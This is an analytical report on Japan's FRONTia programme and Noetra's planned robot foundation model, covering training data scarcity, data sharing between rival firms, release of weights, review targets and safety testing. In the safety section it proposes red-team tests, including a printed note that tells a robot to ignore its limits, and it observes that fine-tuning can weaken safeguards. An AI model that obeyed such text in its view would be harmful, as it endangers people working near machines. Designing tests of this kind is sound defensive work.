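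American start-ups have worked on a much larger scale. Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling and was adding 10,000 hours a week. The same month, Physical Intelligence reported that having its robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso. Real practice therefore seems to improve robots' performance a great deal, and Japan's foreign competitors are already doing a lot of it.

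What one robot learns is also hard to transfer to another. A movement that works for an arm with six joints and a two-fingered gripper may be impossible for one with seven joints and a suction cup. AIST's robotics group is working on "cross-embodiment learning", which aims to train one model on recordings from different machines. If this worked well, Fanuc's recordings could help train a Yaskawa robot, and a shared Japanese dataset would become much more valuable. The group is also studying how robots adapt to changes in the real world, and how a VLA model might let people and robots share a task.

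NEDO requires developers who answer its call for robot foundation models to test them where they are meant to work, with a partner that will decide whether to adopt them. This is a sensible safeguard against models that work only in demonstrations. The first call covered only vehicles, drones and ships that use public roads and routes, so it excluded the bracket-picking arm. NEDO planned to invite bids for multi-purpose robots from April 2026. METI and NEDO can also tell developers which base model to use, or which model to use to make synthetic data. Officials could use this power to give Noetra's model its first users, even if a better one were available.

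### Why the data is scarce

Domae describes the shortage as a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens come to perhaps 11 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 90,000 years to read them, far longer than the running time of any existing collection of robot recordings.

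The comparison is loose, since an hour of video contains different information from an hour of reading, but it shows why the number of working robots matters. A thousand robots would need a century to record 100,000 years of work. Ten million, the government's target for 2040, could do it in under four days. Robots in use would supply the data needed to improve them, but few customers will buy them until they improve. Much of the data would also be nearly worthless for training, because robots would record the same easy picks over and over.

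Data on physical properties is harder to collect than pictures. A dry bracket and an oily one can look identical on camera, and the difference appears only in the force on the gripper. A force reading is also of little use without the sensor's position and calibration and the tool's weight. Wear takes even longer to record, because somebody has to follow the same gripper pad for months and note when it begins to slip.

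Japanese factories have some of this information. 商傳媒 reports that the government is counting on unpublished production data about wear, heat and vibration, which workers have traditionally judged from experience. A model cannot train directly on that experience. A veteran worker may know from the sound that a bearing is failing, while the factory's log contains only "machine 4 noisy, adjusted". To make the entry useful for training, someone has to match it with a sound recording and find out what the adjustment was.

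AIST's researchers are trying to reduce how much real data models need. Hirokatsu Kataoka's *視覚基盤モデルの構築* describes generating training images from mathematical formulas, which avoids disputes over copyright and privacy, and combining a large amount of artificial data with a little real data. These methods are most obviously useful for vision. For friction, the real data has to include the important measurements, even if there is little of it.

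### Who is collecting it

NEDO wants companies to share robot data but compete on robot models. AIRoA, the robot industry body, runs the shared data platform. Under NEDO's guidelines for the platform project, *「ポスト5G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボティクス分野の生成AI基盤モデルの開発に向けたデータプラットフォームに係る開発（委託）」に係る公募要領* (2025), a bidder could request up to 20.5 billion yen over four years. The work continues only if it passes a review about halfway through. NEDO also judged bids on whether the bidder would publish data, models and know-how widely enough to benefit other Japanese developers.

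The 20.5 billion yen is only about 2 per cent of the 1 trillion yen expected for FRONTia. If remote-controlled recording cost 10,000 yen an hour for the operator, the robot and the space (a guess), the whole sum would buy about 2 million hours. That is more than seven times the hours Generalist AI reported in 2025, and could make a very useful dataset. But it is still only about 230 years of recordings, and the money also has to pay for the platform. FRONTia could probably gain more from doubling this budget than from buying 2 per cent more computing equipment.

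GENIAC supports two other kinds of data project. Its "AI-Ready" projects develop methods for turning manufacturers' existing records into training data, for instance by synchronising the timestamps of machine logs, video and audio. METI wants other companies to be able to copy these methods. The second kind builds new datasets and systems for exchanging them. At the July workshop, 22 GENIAC companies from these programmes met FRONTia's researchers. METI's Toshikazu Okuya told the workshop that FRONTia and GENIAC would work together on datasets of physical phenomena such as friction and touch, but he did not give a size or date.

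Noetra's shareholders could also send their data elsewhere. The day before FRONTia's launch, NVIDIA announced that SoftBank Corp., Sony Group, NEC and Honda's research company intended to join its Cosmos Coalition, which develops open world models. Preferred Networks and AIRoA were also on the list. Members can use NVIDIA's platform, which includes datasets, and contribute to it. They could still help Noetra after joining, but all of Noetra's core members would be backing a rival world model that already exists, and they may have little patience with a Japanese one that arrives in fiscal 2030.

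### Rules for storage and access

The plans are clearer about where the data will stay than about who may see it. Crypto News Australia's *Japanese Giants Unite to Build the Brain Behind the World's Machines* reports that all training and data processing will remain in Japan. SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, expects Noetra to be central to creating a place where companies can use their data securely. 台灣產經新聞網 adds that Noetra will follow Japan's revised foreign exchange and trade law when it supplies its models to Japanese companies.

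A manufacturer cannot tell from any of this whether an engineer seconded from a competitor could open its files. NEDO's basic plan for FRONTia has no rules on who may store, read or delete a company's records, and neither does the partners' launch statement. AIRoA's project is further ahead because NEDO applies its general data management policy to it. But a policy for publicly funded robot recordings may not suit the private records of a car-parts factory.

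Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects trade secrets that are useful, not publicly known, and managed as secrets. A manufacturer that put its records into a loosely run pool could lose this protection. Since 2019 the Act has also protected certain large datasets that a company shares only with chosen recipients and controls electronically, for example with passwords. This suits a data pool well, but a company would still do better to prevent a leak than to sue after one. It would also be hard to prove that a rival had learned something from a model's weights.

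### Two rivals and one pool of data

Suppose two competing makers of car parts, A and B, each have recordings of 10,000 robot picks. A's robots handle oily steel brackets and B's handle dry aluminium ones. Each company has about 200 recordings in which the part slipped, almost all involving its own type of bracket. A model trained on both sets should cope better with a new material than a model trained on either alone.

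The raw recordings would tell a rival much more than how brackets slip. If A's robot starts a pick every 6 seconds, B can work out that the line handles 600 parts an hour. The camera may show a bracket for a car that nobody has announced. The proportion of slips gives away the quality of A's process. A and B could remove most of this in five steps:

1. They delete part numbers and clock times, but keep the timing within each pick.
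2. They send all the slips but only some of the successful picks, so that the proportion of failures no longer means anything.
3. They replace pictures of secret parts with artificial pictures of an ordinary bracket that has the same weight, thickness and surface.
4. A neutral custodian, perhaps AIST, stores the two sets separately. Only the training program can read both.
5. The custodian tests the model on picks it held back from each company, and checks whether the model can be made to reproduce any of the recordings.

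After the third step, the model is no longer trained on the real parts, so it may be worse at recognising them, and each company would have to correct this with private training afterwards. The companies could also use federated learning, in which they keep their recordings on their own systems, train separate copies of the model and send the custodian only the changes to the weights. This exposes less data, but the changes can still reveal something about it, and training a very large model this way is slow and awkward.

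Whether A takes part also depends on what it would get without taking part. Noetra intends to release its weights in Japan, so A could benefit from B's recordings without contributing its own. Suppose the model is worth 40 million yen a year to each company with no data from either, 70 million with one company's data, and 100 million with both. A's yearly gain then depends on how much sharing its secrets costs it:

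| Who shares | A's gain if sharing costs it 40 million yen | A's gain if sharing costs it 10 million yen |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 million | 90 million |
| Only A | 30 million | 60 million |
| Only B | 70 million | 70 million |
| Neither | 40 million | 40 million |

Whatever B does, A does better by keeping its data at the higher cost and by sharing it at the lower cost. B is in the same position, so at the higher cost neither shares and each gains 40 million, although each would have gained 60 million if both had shared. The figures are invented, but a company does better by keeping its data whenever the cost of exposure exceeds the extra value that its own data adds for it (30 million here).

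Appeals to national interest are therefore unlikely to bring in the best data. Noetra can make sharing data less burdensome with steps like those above, or more rewarding by making sure the model works well on contributors' own parts. It also has to let companies withdraw, which is difficult after training because deleting their recordings does not remove what is already in the model's weights. A company may therefore want Noetra to leave its data out of the next model and set a clear date for that model to replace the old one.

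### Results by December 2026

As of early December 2026, Noetra does not seem to have released a model or a technical paper, so every judgement of its technical ability still rests on its engineers' work for previous employers. The lack of releases is not a sign of trouble, because the first model is not due until the end of March 2027.

Other Japanese developers have kept releasing language models. On 28 September, NII published three LLM-jp-4.1 models with about 8.6, 32 and 33 billion parameters (春夏冬, 2026, *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応*). The licence allows companies to use and change them freely. NII used about 35 billion tokens for post-training, roughly three times as many as for the previous series. The models can now call other programs, which is essential for an agent. Noetra's first model is supposed to do much the same work, so it will compete with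 free Japanese models as well as foreign ones.

The most relevant robotics results come from AIST, which planned its own project on foundation models for the physical world in fiscal 2023, well before FRONTia. In a summary of work on the ABCI 3.0 supercomputer up to March 2026, an AIST team describes RoboManipBaselines, open software that compares how different robots learn by imitation and also handles touch sensors. The team has published a dataset for training robots, with advice on how to collect such data. It has also developed a method that generates training data automatically from a single remote-controlled demonstration, and *Advanced Robotics* has accepted the paper. Robot makers can already use the software and the dataset with any model.

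## Who gets the models and how success is judged

Companies in Japan should be able to download Noetra's first model by the end of March 2027. Outside experts should also have reviewed the project by then, before METI releases the second year's money. As of early December 2026, Noetra and NEDO do not seem to have published a licence for the model or the scores it has to reach, so it isn't yet clear what companies may do with it or what would count as failure.

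### Who can download the weights

NEDO says in its summary of the winning proposal that Noetra will publish the trained weights within Japan during the project and that work to spread the results will continue after it ends. NVIDIA says its equipment will support the development of "open" multimodal models, which usually means anyone in the world can download the weights. Noetra and its core members promise in their joint launch statement models "made available externally and released in stages", without naming a country. NEDO's version is probably the most authoritative, because NEDO is paying for the work and will own most of the results.

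NEDO has not defined who counts as domestic. In its basic plan, NEDO promises the weights to Japan's model developers and users, which could mean Japanese-owned companies. In its call for proposals, NEDO describes the model as infrastructure for a broad range of businesses in Japan, which suggests any company that operates there. The difference matters for companies with a foot in two countries:

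| Who wants the weights | If ownership decides | If location decides |
|---|---|---|
| A Japanese factory that has not invested in Noetra | Yes | Yes |
| The Osaka office of a German robot maker | Probably not | Yes |
| A Japanese car maker's plant in Thailand | Probably | No |
| A robot start-up in California | No | No |

Non-investors should qualify in either case, since *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* says METI aims to make the model widely available to Japanese companies. Noetra's 44 investors may still get earlier access or more help adapting the model, since nobody has ruled that out.

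The licence will have to specify whether a company can use the model commercially, sell an adapted version and send a copy to a subsidiary abroad. In its contract terms for the Development Track, NEDO explains how Noetra can apply for a licence but does not include a licence for outside users. Earlier Japanese models have very different licences. NII lets companies use and change its newest LLM-jp models freely. SB Intuitions released its largest Sarashina model under a non-commercial licence, according to the list of Japanese models kept by LLM-jp. If Noetra chose similar terms, a factory could not use its model commercially.

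### Japan only or worldwide

The case for releasing the model only in Japan is that Japanese taxpayers are paying for it, and foreign competitors would otherwise get it for free. A Chinese robot maker, for example, could then adapt it and sell machines that compete with those of Fanuc and Yaskawa. A domestic release would also make it harder for foreign rivals to extract any information the model had retained from Japanese field data.

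How much protection this gives depends on how good the model is. If Noetra's first language model only matches free models that anyone can download, foreigners lose nothing by going without it. The physical model planned for fiscal 2030 would be more valuable to a competitor, and it should contain much more field data.

Keeping a file in one country is also difficult when hundreds of companies hold copies. NEDO could check each company's identity before the download, perhaps with G Biz ID, the government login it already asks applicants to use, and the licence could forbid companies to pass the file on. These measures would stop most careless sharing, but nobody could recall a leaked copy.

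Exports are a harder problem. Robot makers are likely to run small models derived from Noetra's on the robots' own computers, so a buyer in Germany would receive the derived model's weights with the robot. A licence that prevented this would stop Japanese companies from using the model in the products they most want to sell abroad. In its April slides, METI shows Japan's AI products expanding into the "Global South" and other foreign markets, so it will probably have to allow these exports. The licence could set different terms for the large original model and the small versions inside products.

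Export controls also complicate access to the models. Under Japan's foreign exchange and trade law, a company needs a permit to give certain listed technologies to people abroad, or to residents of Japan who are under strong foreign influence. The law can also cover unlisted technology that might have a military use, but it generally exempts technology published for anyone to obtain. Releasing the weights worldwide could therefore be legally simpler than reserving them for approved companies in Japan, because reserved weights may not count as public.

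Releasing the model worldwide would also bring in more people to find faults, write tools and adapt it to other chips. Alibaba's Qwen models are useful to Japanese companies such as Asilla partly because anyone can download them. Noetra's partners at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and Cambridge could work with the Japanese model more easily.

In an earlier project, NEDO accepted a compromise under which the Tokyo company ABEJA publishes results but withholds models trained on companies' data. Noetra could follow the same rule for its first model, but this would be harder for its last, the physical model. That model needs companies' field data, so Noetra would have to withhold the model that robot makers want most.

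Releasing the language model worldwide would make sense, since it contains little to protect. Noetra could then limit the models trained on field data to registered companies in Japan and their plants abroad. NEDO asked bidders for a clear strategy on what to publish and what to protect, but it also wants a consultant to advise on this, so the policy may still change.

### Who reviews the work

METI's April slides describe frequent light checks and less frequent reviews that control the money. NEDO plans two larger evaluations as well:

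| Review | Timing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Check-in | Every quarter | To spot risks and adjust the plan |
| Stage gate for the budget request | Once a year | To approve the next year's plan and request |
| Stage gate for payment | Once a year | To approve the release of the money |
| Interim evaluation | Fiscal 2028 | To judge the project at about its midpoint |
| Final evaluation | Fiscal 2030 | To judge the project as it ends |

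METI expects outside experts on global AI trends to sit on the panels for the check-ins and stage gates. METI's governing board helps set and revise the goals, and NEDO's technical committee advises on whether Noetra's plans and staff are adequate to meet them.

NEDO wants its experts to use the stage gates to assess the models whose weights Noetra has released, consider progress in Japan and abroad, and decide whether the work should continue. NEDO can change the work, raise or cut the budget, or stop the project.

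NEDO and METI do not seem to have published any stage-gate results as of early December 2026. The first year's review can take place as late as March 2027, so the results are not overdue. METI says it will publish them, with some allowance for confidential information, but makes no such promise for the quarterly check-ins.

The two larger evaluations are awkwardly timed. The interim target is due in March 2029, the last month of fiscal 2028, and the final target in March 2031, the last month of fiscal 2030. Unless NEDO moves the evaluations, which it says it may do, the evaluators will have to judge models that are unfinished or only days old. The interim evaluation also comes too late to inform the decision on a second contract, because the first contract ends in March 2028.

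The consultant will have considerable influence. According to its specification, NEDO will pay up to 2.8 billion yen for work until March 2028. The consultant is to track research abroad, write quarterly reports, recommend changes to Noetra's plans, and help draft the criteria and benchmarks for the stage gates. NEDO also wants the consultant to build the programme's website, hold events and promote the programme overseas. It is hard to promote a project and also help judge it impartially. NEDO could avoid this conflict quite cheaply by giving the publicity work to someone else.

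### The official targets

METI published a first version of its targets on 13 April 2026 and said it would keep revising them. Besides private investment, which has no target figure yet, they are:

| Target | Deadline | How METI will measure it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model a year with released weights | Fiscal 2026 to 2030 | By counting the models |
| Benchmark scores, still unset in April | Fiscal 2026 and 2028 | From reports by Noetra and AIST, and interviews |
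| 30 papers at major conferences, then 60 | Fiscal 2026 and 2028 | From conference records |
| Use by 80 per cent of state-supported firms that put physical AI into practice | Fiscal 2030 | From reports and interviews |
| Over 30 per cent of the world AI-robot market, about 20 trillion yen | 2040 | Method undecided |
| A contribution to cutting about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide | 2035 | Method undecided |

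The target of **one model a year** is the easiest to check and to meet. METI sets no minimum size or quality for a model that counts towards it, so Noetra could meet it by releasing a small version of the previous year's model each March. The number of releases therefore doesn't measure progress, but regular releases are still useful because outsiders can download and test the models.

METI left the target benchmark scores for fiscal 2026 to the committee that chose Noetra, and those for fiscal 2028 to the later review panels. NEDO judged bidders on whether they had set numerical targets, so Noetra's proposal probably contains some. NEDO could publish those targets before the first model appears, so that nobody could adjust the standard afterwards.

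NEDO says there are no established measures for multimodal ability, so it will review the tests every year. That is reasonable, because a test that separates good models from poor ones in 2026 may be too easy by 2028. But the panels could drop a test because Noetra did badly on it. If they kept the old tests alongside the new ones for a year or two, readers could tell whether a test was dropped for being too easy or because of Noetra's score.

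A bigger weakness is that METI plans to collect the scores through reports and interviews with the organisations doing the work, and a developer can easily choose settings and examples that favour its own model. The reviewers will have the weights, so they could run the tests themselves or pay an independent laboratory to.

METI counts papers from the project's joint research at conferences such as CVPR (computer vision) and ICRA (robotics). It wants three per research theme, and its targets of 30 papers for fiscal 2026 and 60 for fiscal 2028 imply 10 themes and then 20. It is unclear whether the 60 papers are for one year or a running total. If they are a running total, the researchers would need only 30 more in the two years after fiscal 2026.

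The first deadline is oddly early. If the contract began in September 2026, the researchers had about seven months to do the work, write it up and get it accepted at a conference. Submissions are usually due in September for ICRA and in November for CVPR, so many of the first 30 papers would have to come from work already under way. The target may measure how many existing papers researchers attribute to FRONTia. Even new papers could describe good research that never improves Noetra's model.

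One measure of success is whether 80 per cent of firms use the model. METI counts only firms that receive a certain level of state support. A firm counts as using the model if it develops a specialised model from it or develops its own AI with synthetic data that the model has produced, which could be as little as one batch of images.

Suppose the government supports 20 firms and 16 of them use Noetra's model, which meets the 80 per cent target exactly. If another 200 firms work on physical AI without support and all use foreign models, Noetra's share of all 220 firms is about 7 per cent. Officials could also reach the target by requiring supported firms to use the model, as METI and NEDO can already do in some robot projects. The unsupported firms' choices would be much better evidence, since those firms have no reason to choose Noetra's model unless it is useful.

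**The world market.** METI takes its forecast of a 60 trillion yen market in 2040 from an article by the consultancy McKinsey, then takes a third of it, or 20 trillion yen. The share and the sales figure could easily diverge if the market turns out to be a different size. In a 30 trillion yen market, Japanese companies could win a 30 per cent share with sales of only 9 trillion. In a 100 trillion yen market, sales of 20 trillion would be a share of only 20 per cent.

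Whether Japan reaches the target would depend on motors, prices, repair services and exchange rates as well as software. Japanese companies could reach it with robots that run American models, or Noetra could build an excellent model while cheaper Chinese machines took most of the market. The target date is nine years after FRONTia ends, so FRONTia's reviewers will not be able to use the result.

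The estimated saving of 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide is for AI in general, and most of it could happen without Noetra. NEDO has asked the consultant to propose ways of measuring both the saving and the market share, so METI set these figures before it knew how to check them.

NEDO has much clearer targets for a smaller project. In NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*, the Japanese company Atom plans to develop a two-legged robot with five-fingered hands for factories and warehouses. It aims to have 200 robots in total and 150,000 hours of usable data by September 2029. The robot should succeed at 90 per cent of tasks in conditions it has trained for and 75 per cent in unfamiliar places.

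Those rates are far too low for unsupervised work. At one attempt every 10 seconds, a robot with a 75 per cent success rate would fail 90 times an hour. Atom also wrote its own test, although it plans to publish the test. Even so, readers will be able to tell whether the company has succeeded, and NEDO could set the same kind of target for robots that use Noetra's model.

### Safety tests for a model that moves machines

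None of METI's indicators measures safety. Noetra intends to work on it, and at the July workshop Noetra's Yoshihisa Ijiri listed safety features among the Development Track's aims (GENIAC, 2026). NEDO has asked the consultant to look at safety design and at how to evaluate multi-purpose robots that take over human work. Neither Noetra nor NEDO has said what tests a model must pass before release.

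Japan has no general law that requires developers to test a foundation model for safety before publishing it, but voluntary guidance exists. Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration* (2026) reports that AIST and four other organisations published quality guidelines and evaluation protocols for multimodal AI in May, under another NEDO project. The guidelines and protocols cover risks from planning to operation. NEDO could easily require Noetra to follow them, but someone other than AIST should then check the results, because AIST is Noetra's partner.

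Stricter rules apply once somebody puts the model in a machine. Robot makers and installers normally assess risks under international standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for robots that help people at close quarters. Japanese workplace rules generally require employers to fence off industrial robots unless a risk assessment shows that contact would not be dangerous. For exports to the European Union, new machinery rules that apply from January 2027 require an outside body to check certain safety components that use machine learning.

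Engineers usually meet these standards by keeping the AI model out of the safety system. For the arm that picks mixed brackets out of a bin, the model plans the movement, but a simpler controller limits the arm's speed and force. If a scanner detects a person too close, that controller stops the arm regardless of the model's output.

The required reliability explains why. A common standard for such a stop function allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure:

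- One robot running day and night would take about 340 years.
- A thousand robots would take about four months.
- Any update to the model could mean starting again.

Engineers can calculate the risk in a simple circuit from the known failure rates of its parts and install two of each part. They have no comparable method for a model with a trillion parameters.

A separate controller still leaves some dangers. An arm that moves slowly enough to be safe empty-handed can cut someone if it is holding a sharp bracket. It can also put the wrong bolt in a car's brakes without ever exceeding a limit. The model itself therefore needs testing too, and for the bracket-picking arm the tests could include these:

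1. Someone puts a gloved dummy hand in the bin, to find out whether the model treats it as a part.
2. The testers smear oil on the camera lens. The model should stop and ask for help when it cannot see properly.
3. They leave a printed note in view telling the robot to ignore its limits. Multimodal models can read text in pictures and sometimes mistake it for an instruction.
4. The developers adapt the model to another factory and repeat all the tests, because further training can weaken safeguards.

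Noetra can run tests like these on its own model, but it cannot test every version that other companies make from it. The robot maker will have to test its own version. If Noetra kept a register of users, it could warn everyone who had downloaded a faulty model, as a car maker does in a recall. It could do this whether it released the weights in Japan or worldwide.

### A review that could go either way

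Imagine the stage gate in early 2028, shortly before NEDO's first contract ends. Noetra has released a model every year and has just published an early version of its multimodal model. An independent laboratory compares it with the best free foreign model that would run on the same computer. These figures are invented:

| Test | Noetra's model | Free foreign model |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning, out of 100 | 61 | 74 |
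| Questions about Japanese maintenance manuals, out of 100 | 82 | 80 |
| Choosing a grip from photographs of a bin, out of 100 | 58 | 66 |
| Electricity per task, in watt-hours | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Noetra has met the target of one model a year. It trails foreign competitors on reasoning and gripping objects, is slightly ahead on Japanese manuals, and uses a third less electricity. The reviewers can take this comparison into account because NEDO tells them to consider technical progress abroad. They can continue the project unchanged, revise its goals, change its budget or recommend that NEDO end it. No published rule links scores to these decisions.

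The timing limits the reviewers a little, because the cabinet will normally have approved the draft budget for the next fiscal year in December, before the review. They can still advise against releasing the money, but officials would then have to explain why they had asked for it.

Factories will adapt whichever model they choose, so a model with a lower score could still prove better after adaptation. The reviewers could ask a laboratory to train both models further on the same 500 hours of factory recordings, then use each to control the same robot arm. If the arm succeeded in 88 per cent of its picks with Noetra's model and 85 per cent with the foreign one, the domestic model would have shown some value for robots. A gap that small could easily be chance with 100 picks per model, but would be fairly convincing with 2,000, which would take under six hours per model at one pick every 10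 seconds.

If the foreign model still performed clearly better, the reviewers would have good reason to ask for a change of plan. Noetra could start its next model from the foreign weights, licence permitting, and spend the savings on field data. METI and NEDO would probably then have to revise the basic plan, because the programme's stated aim is a domestic model. Noetra's engineers would also get less practice in pre-training unless the company kept a smaller team on it. NEDO has asked its consultant to prepare alternative plans in case the model's design has to change, which could make the switch less disruptive.

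The reviewers might also keep a weaker model as a backup if foreign suppliers cut off access, but they should then test whether it can do the job. A few factories could switch from their usual foreign model to Noetra's for a week and record how much output they lose. A loss of 5 per cent might be acceptable in an emergency, but a loss of half would make the model a poor backup.

The Digital Agency's blind trial already compares domestic models with Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova on office work, according to eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026). METI could organise a similar trial for robots, measuring failed picks and stoppages instead of users' preferences.

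A reader who wants to judge the real reviews should ask for:

- scores from someone other than Noetra, next to those of the best free model available on the same date;
- success rates on real robots, with the number of attempts and the amount of human help;
- the number of companies that use the model without state support and are still using it a year later;
- safety results for each release, including the tests it failed;
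- the reviewers' reasons, and the result that would have led them to stop the project.

Universities and companies in Japan could produce the first two themselves once Noetra releases its weights. Only METI and NEDO can supply the last, and METI's allowance for confidentiality lets officials leave it out.
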